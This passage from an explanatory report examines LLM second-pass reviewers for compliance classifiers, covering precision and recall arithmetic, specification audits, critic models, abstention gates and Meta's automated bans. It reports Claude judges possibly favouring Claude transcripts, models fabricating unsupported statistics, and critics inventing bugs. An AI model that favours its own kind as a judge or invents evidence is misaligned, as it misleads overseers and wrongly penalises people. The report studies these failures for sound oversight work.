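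The researchers spot-checked flagged violations and read conversations that had scored below the thresholds to look for missed violations. Spot checks can catch obvious mistakes, but only a blind review of a random sample would give an error rate for the reviewers.

Petri's flags were incomplete. A second tool, SURF, searches many single prompts for those that most reliably produce a given failure, and it found violations of some tenets for which Petri had found none. Most of SURF's confirmed violations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were fabricated claims, such as statistics with no data behind them. The reviewers would not have found these violations by reading Petri's flags, however carefully they read them.

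### Models that judge their own developer's rules

The audit used Claude models to review compliance with Claude's constitution, so the reviewers might have favoured other Claude models or misread the document in the same ways. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured its own transcripts in three of four versions of a grading test, although Sonnet 4.6 was not one of the reviewers in the audit.

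The table gives mixed evidence on whether the reviewers favoured Claude models. Under Anthropic's constitution, they confirmed 35% of flags against Claude models and 51% of flags against the other two. Favouritism would produce this gap, but so would a real difference in behaviour, because a larger share of flags is false when violations are rare. Under OpenAI's specification, the reviewers confirmed 37% of flags against Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to the 39% for all models, and GPT-5.2 at medium effort had a lower violation rate than Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4 also did as badly on Anthropic's constitution as GPT-5.2. The reviewers therefore did not simply favour Claude. They could still misread particular tenets in the same way Claude does, and only people or a different family of models could detect those errors.

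Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) deliberately used developers' own models as judges in *SpecEval*, arguing that a model should at least satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. They tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts written for specifications from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When each developer's model was both subject and judge, 82% of answers were judged compliant for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Averaging over judges from all three developers gave similar scores, but this is only mild evidence against strong favouritism because each average still included the developer's own judge.

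Changing the judge may not help when the rule causes the error. Under OpenAI's specification, models were to try to prevent imminent harm, but with a disclaimer and generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the answers as violations because the instructions were too specific. Ahmed and colleagues consider these verdicts wrong in spirit and blame the wording of the rule. Checking the rationales against the answers would not have exposed the error, because the answers did contain CPR instructions. Another judge that read the rule just as literally would have confirmed the verdicts.

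### What a second pass does to precision and recall

Suppose a second pass reviews the 670 flags in the earlier stream of 10,000 advertisements, of which 180 are correct and 490 are false. If it confirms a share c of the correct flags and rejects a share r of the false ones, precision becomes:

180c / (180c + 490(1 − r))

The table compares two second passes that each confirm 95% of the correct flags:

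| | Correct flags left | False flags left | Precision | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second pass | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| Rejects 80% of false flags | 171 | 98 | 64% | 29 |
| Rejects 40% of false flags | 171 | 294 | 37% | 29 |

Both versions wrongly reject nine real violations, which raises missed violations from 20 to 29 and lowers recall from 90% to 85.5%. The stronger reviewer more than doubles precision, while the weaker one raises it by only ten points. The second pass would have to reject 96% of the false flags to reach 90% precision.

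A second run of the same classifier is likely to reject fewer than 95% of the false flags, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 5% of compliant advertisements. It would reject 95% if its errors in the two runs were independent. But the 490 false flags are advertisements this model has already misread, and whatever misled it the first time, such as "5% a year" resembling a promise, is still in the text. An operator can measure r directly by running the second pass on a few hundred flags that people have labelled.

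Correcting false compliance verdicts requires checking the 9,330 cleared advertisements again, which is a lot of work. If the second pass caught half of the 20 missed violations and wrongly flagged 1% of the compliant advertisements, it would recover 10 violations and add about 93 false ones. Reviewing only the cleared advertisements most likely to break a rule, such as those where the classifier was least confident, would reduce the work but miss violations that the classifier confidently cleared.

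### Hiding the first rationale

An operator has to decide whether to give the second-pass reviewer the first rationale. The rationale lets the reviewer check specific statements, but a reviewer that has to find its own evidence without it is less likely to repeat invented evidence.

In Luo and colleagues' experiment on rejected trading orders, Claude Fable wrongly accepted more orders after reading the trader's explanation, and fewer when it also had to check each claim against the account data. An operator reviewing advertisements can get most of the benefit of both a fresh judgment and a check of the original findings by making two separate calls. The first judges the advertisement against the rule, with no indication of the earlier verdict. The second receives the original findings and checks each one against the advertisement. If the fresh verdict differs, or a finding fails its check,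 a person reviews the case.

The fresh verdict matters most when the first rationale contains a plausible misreading. A reviewer who is told that the savings advertisement "promises 5%" may accept that as close enough to the actual wording, "has paid 5%". They would have to describe the sentence themselves if they had seen only the advertisement.

### Critics that find more faults and invent more

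Asking a reviewer to look for faults can help it find real ones, but can also lead it to invent others. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that pointed out bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. Making its critiques more thorough tended to increase the number of both real and invented bugs it reported. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as the model did alone and invented fewer.

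A more recent system limits this problem by asking about each type of error separately. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe how Amazon Web Services uses LLMs to write rules that detect malicious web requests. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answers two questions about each draft rule:

- What is the probability that it fails to flag some of the malicious requests?
- What is the probability that it targets a feature that merely correlates with the vulnerability?

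The first question is about missed attacks, and the second is about false alarms. The system rejects a draft if the estimated probability of avoiding a missed attack is below 0.5 or the estimated probability of avoiding a false alarm is below 0.7. It then adds the model's reasons to the prompt for the next attempt.

In a test on 50 vulnerabilities, this version produced 67% fewer rules that caused false alarms than a version that relied on synthetic tests alone, and as many correct rules. The gain came from filtering and feedback together, so the test does not show how well the second pass would work as a filter alone. On 100 examples, the combined score separated good rules from bad ones with an AUC of 0.75, which is useful but far from reliable.

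When the model that wrote a rule had to state its confidence in it, the answers always fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and were of little use. The specific questions, which came from discussions with human experts, worked better than general ones about false alarms and missed attacks. Asking how likely a rule was to have problems also worked better than asking how likely it was to be correct.

This last result is consistent with the evidence that leading questions distort verdicts, because asking for the probability of a fault allows the answer "close to zero", whereas "What is wrong with this verdict?" presupposes a fault. For a verdict that an advertisement violates Rule A, the operator could ask, "What is the probability that the cited words only resemble a promise of future returns?" For a compliance verdict, the operator could ask, "What is the probability that the advertisement contains a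 promise that the first pass overlooked?"

Garg and colleagues compared the second model's reasons with those of experts for nine rules. The reasons matched for six. For the other three, the model was overconfident and missed weaknesses that the experts had noticed. Nine rules are too few to estimate how often the model's reasons match those of experts. Claude models both wrote and reviewed the rules, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make the reviews too favourable. Security engineers still review every rule before the company uses it.

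### Giving the reviewer new evidence

The largest gains come from a study in which the second pass received information that a plain prompt lacked. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 433 alarms from a static analysis tool, which searches code for bugs without running it, at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Company reviewers had found that 105 were real bugs and 328 were false, so the tool's precision was 24%, close to the 27% in the stream of advertisements.

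Four LLMs then reviewed the alarms in six ways. The ranges show the lowest and highest result among the four models:

| Second pass | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24–40% | 76–94% |
| Examples in the prompt | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| Description of the bug type | 52–65% | 54–87% |
| Surrounding code added (LLM4SA) | 84–96% | 65–86% |
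| Program analysis added (LLM4PFA) | 94–98% | 75–88% |

A second pass with the basic prompt was hardly better than no second pass. With GPT-4o, it removed 45% of the false alarms but also discarded 34% of the real bugs, so precision rose only from 24% to 28%. Telling the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

LLM4SA supplied much more of the code around each alarm, including the functions that call the suspicious code and the functions it calls. LLM4PFA used a program to extract the conditions under which execution could reach the suspected bug, and an LLM-based agent then worked out whether those conditions could all hold at once. LLM4PFA raised precision to between 83% and 93%, but it still discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs. Du and colleagues note that the company expects a method to keep at least 90% of them.

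The same principle applies to an advertisement, even though it has no execution path. If the first pass covered only page one, the reviewer should receive page two. If the verdict depends on whether the product is an investment, the reviewer should receive the product record. A second model given the same page and rule can add only another reading of them. Extra background can also confuse a model, so the operator should supply only evidence that bears on the disputed finding and label its source.

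These figures probably overstate how well an LLM can review another LLM's output. The first pass at Tencent was a conventional program, whose mistakes differ from an LLM's. The researchers also excluded alarms with incomplete code or unresolved labels, and covered only three common types of bug. The methods failed more often on long functions with many conditions. On the other hand, newer models might do better, since the four tested included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, which are well behind the frontier.

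The second pass took 2 to 110 seconds per alarm and cost at most $0.12, while employees estimated that a person needed 10 to 20 minutes.

### Letting the model decline to answer

Sometimes neither pass has enough information, and it is best for the model to abstain. The simplest method is to instruct the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The alternative is a gate, which is code that blocks an answer when measurable signs of support are weak.

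Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested both. The gate combines three scores between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. P measures how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. If S, the support deficit, is above 0.55, the gate replaces the answer with an abstention.

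The test had 50 questions. Ten had an answer in the supplied text, and for the other 40 the right response was to abstain, because the text lacked the answer or contained contradictory ones. The table gives the share of all questions on which the model gave an unsupported or wrong answer:

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
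| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Adding the gate to the instruction helped only the weakest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Hintsanen concludes that the two methods work best together. The gate prevented one more error in 50 for that model, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did as well with the instruction alone. The gate helped GPT-3.5 Turbo more in a second test of 100 questions with no supporting text. With the instruction alone, the model abstained on 62 of them, and with the gate it abstained on all 100. The two stronger models abstained on all 100 with the instruction alone.

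The instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstain on one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate blocked none of the answers to these questions. The gate did poorly when two sources contradicted each other. Both models usually picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, and the gate let through 70% of these answers.

A classifier's worst mistakes can look well supported. Suppose it cites "Talk to an adviser before you invest" as the risk warning in all three samples, so A is 1. If P is 0.8 and C is 0.6, then S is 0.2, far below the threshold, and the gate passes a false compliance verdict. This kind of gate can catch invented evidence that changes between samples, but the support test is needed to catch a misreading that repeats in every sample.

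Another reason to start with the instruction is that it requires fewer model calls. The combined method takes about 22 calls per question, or 220,000 for the stream of 10,000 advertisements. Applied only to the 670 flags, it would take about 14,700. Garg and colleagues used an instruction when they extended their system to less structured descriptions of vulnerabilities. They gave the model an explicit option to refuse when a description contained too little information, and it refused on inputs they had deliberately left incomplete.

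Abstention saves work only if it sends a manageable number of cases to people. Suppose the second pass can now abstain on some of the 670 flags:

| | Confirmed | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 correct flags | 160 | 4 | 16 |
| 490 false flags | 40 | 350 | 100 |

People would review 116 advertisements instead of 670. At ten minutes each, that takes about 19 hours instead of 112. If the reviewers decide every case correctly, precision is 81% and missed violations rise from 20 to 24. An operator should report the abstention rate beside precision and recall, because a classifier can score well on the cases it decides by abstaining on the hard ones.

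### Where doubtful cases go

Some systems resolve uncertain cases with a fixed rule. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system that checks AI agents' decisions against a company's written rules, with invoice processing as the example. When a first check finds a possible violation, the system runs the check twice more and reports a violation only if all three runs agree. It requires 90% confidence for a violation and 70% for an ambiguous case, which it treats as compliant.

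Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues state that the triple check dramatically reduces false positives, but they give no error rates. The effect depends on how often the three runs make the same errors. If their errors were independent, requiring all three to agree would cut false violations in the stream of advertisements from 490 to about one. It would also raise missed violations from 20 to 54, because all three runs would flag only 73% of the real violations. If the three runs always made the same errors, requiring agreement would not change either number.

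Treating ambiguous cases as compliant shifts the remaining errors towards false compliance. That may suit a system that would otherwise send staff too many false alarms, but it is a poor fit for requirements such as Rule B.

The specification audit shows how much the violation count can depend on how borderline cases are treated. A breakdown of the two review rounds covers 153 flags under Anthropic's constitution, fewer than the table above, so the proportions are more informative than the totals. In the first round, the reviewers confirmed 67 flags, rejected 29 and called 57 borderline. In the second round, they had to decide the borderline cases and confirmed 32 of the 57, for a total of 99 violations. Counting every borderline case as compliant would have given 67 violations, and counting every one as a violation would have given 124. An operator who publishes a violation rate should therefore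 also publish the number of borderline cases and how the system resolved them.

### What a human reviewer needs to see

A person can correct both passes only with enough material to disagree with them. A screen that shows a verdict and a fluent rationale invites the reviewer to approve it. To judge the case independently, the reviewer needs:

- the whole text, in the form in which the model received it
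- the version of the rule that applied, with its definitions and exceptions
- each finding, with its quotation highlighted in the text and the result of any automatic check
- for a missing statement, the passages that came closest to meeting the requirement

It also matters whether reviewers decide before or after seeing the model's verdict. Deciding first, as in an audit, takes longer, so an operator might require it for a random sample and show reviewers the model's rationale from the start in other cases.

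Du and colleagues report that explanations cut the average review at Tencent from about 10 minutes to 3, and that even partly inaccurate explanations helped reviewers find the issue sooner. The time saving doesn't show whether the decisions stayed as accurate. A reviewer who spends three minutes on a case may accept an invented exception that ten minutes of reading would have exposed. Adding a few cases with known errors to the review queue would show whether this happens.

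Human attention also limits how much an automated system can usefully produce. Garg and colleagues restricted the number of vulnerabilities their system processed so that the engineers making the final decision could keep up.

Tencent uses its second human review to catch the more harmful mistake. A developer inspects each alarm, and a different reviewer checks any that the developer calls false, because a wrongly dismissed alarm would leave a bug in the software. The specification audit's review rounds instead rechecked flags to remove false violations. A platform that deletes accounts should have a second person check the deletions, while a regulator worried about missing risk warnings should have a second person check a sample of the advertisements that passed.

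### Appeals

An appeal gives the person affected a chance to correct a false violation, but only if it adds something the earlier review lacked. In the stream of advertisements, the better second pass left 98 false violations. Both passes had misjudged all 98, so a third call to a similar model, with the same text and rule, would probably uphold many of them.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report about a couple who taught English to nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its fraud and deception rules, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. In March 2026, Meta had announced that AI would handle more enforcement decisions and appeals. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

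In another case, a Toronto woman lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile, according to Canadian news reports cited in *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule she had broken. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has raised "due process concerns" about account bans, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) also reports restrictions on the Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a US Senate candidate, all of which Meta blamed on errors in its systems.

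Meta disputes that AI has made enforcement worse. A spokesman told the New York Times that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Constantin gives no underlying data for the percentages, so outsiders cannot check them.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether invented evidence caused any of these bans. The older tools may not have been LLM classifiers. In one case that Constantin describes, hackers had taken over the accounts of a woman whom Meta accused of sharing child abuse material, so the forbidden content may really have been there. Other bans could have come from a mistaken match with a known image, an overly strict rule or a model that misread a post. To distinguish these causes, outsiders would need the rule, the content at issue and the rationale, which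 the users in these reports did not receive.

Giving users that information would make appeals more useful. The author of the savings advertisement can do little with a notice that it "doesn't follow our rules". If the notice cites Rule A and quotes "guaranteed 5%", the author can reply that the advertisement does not contain those words, and a reviewer can confirm this with a search.
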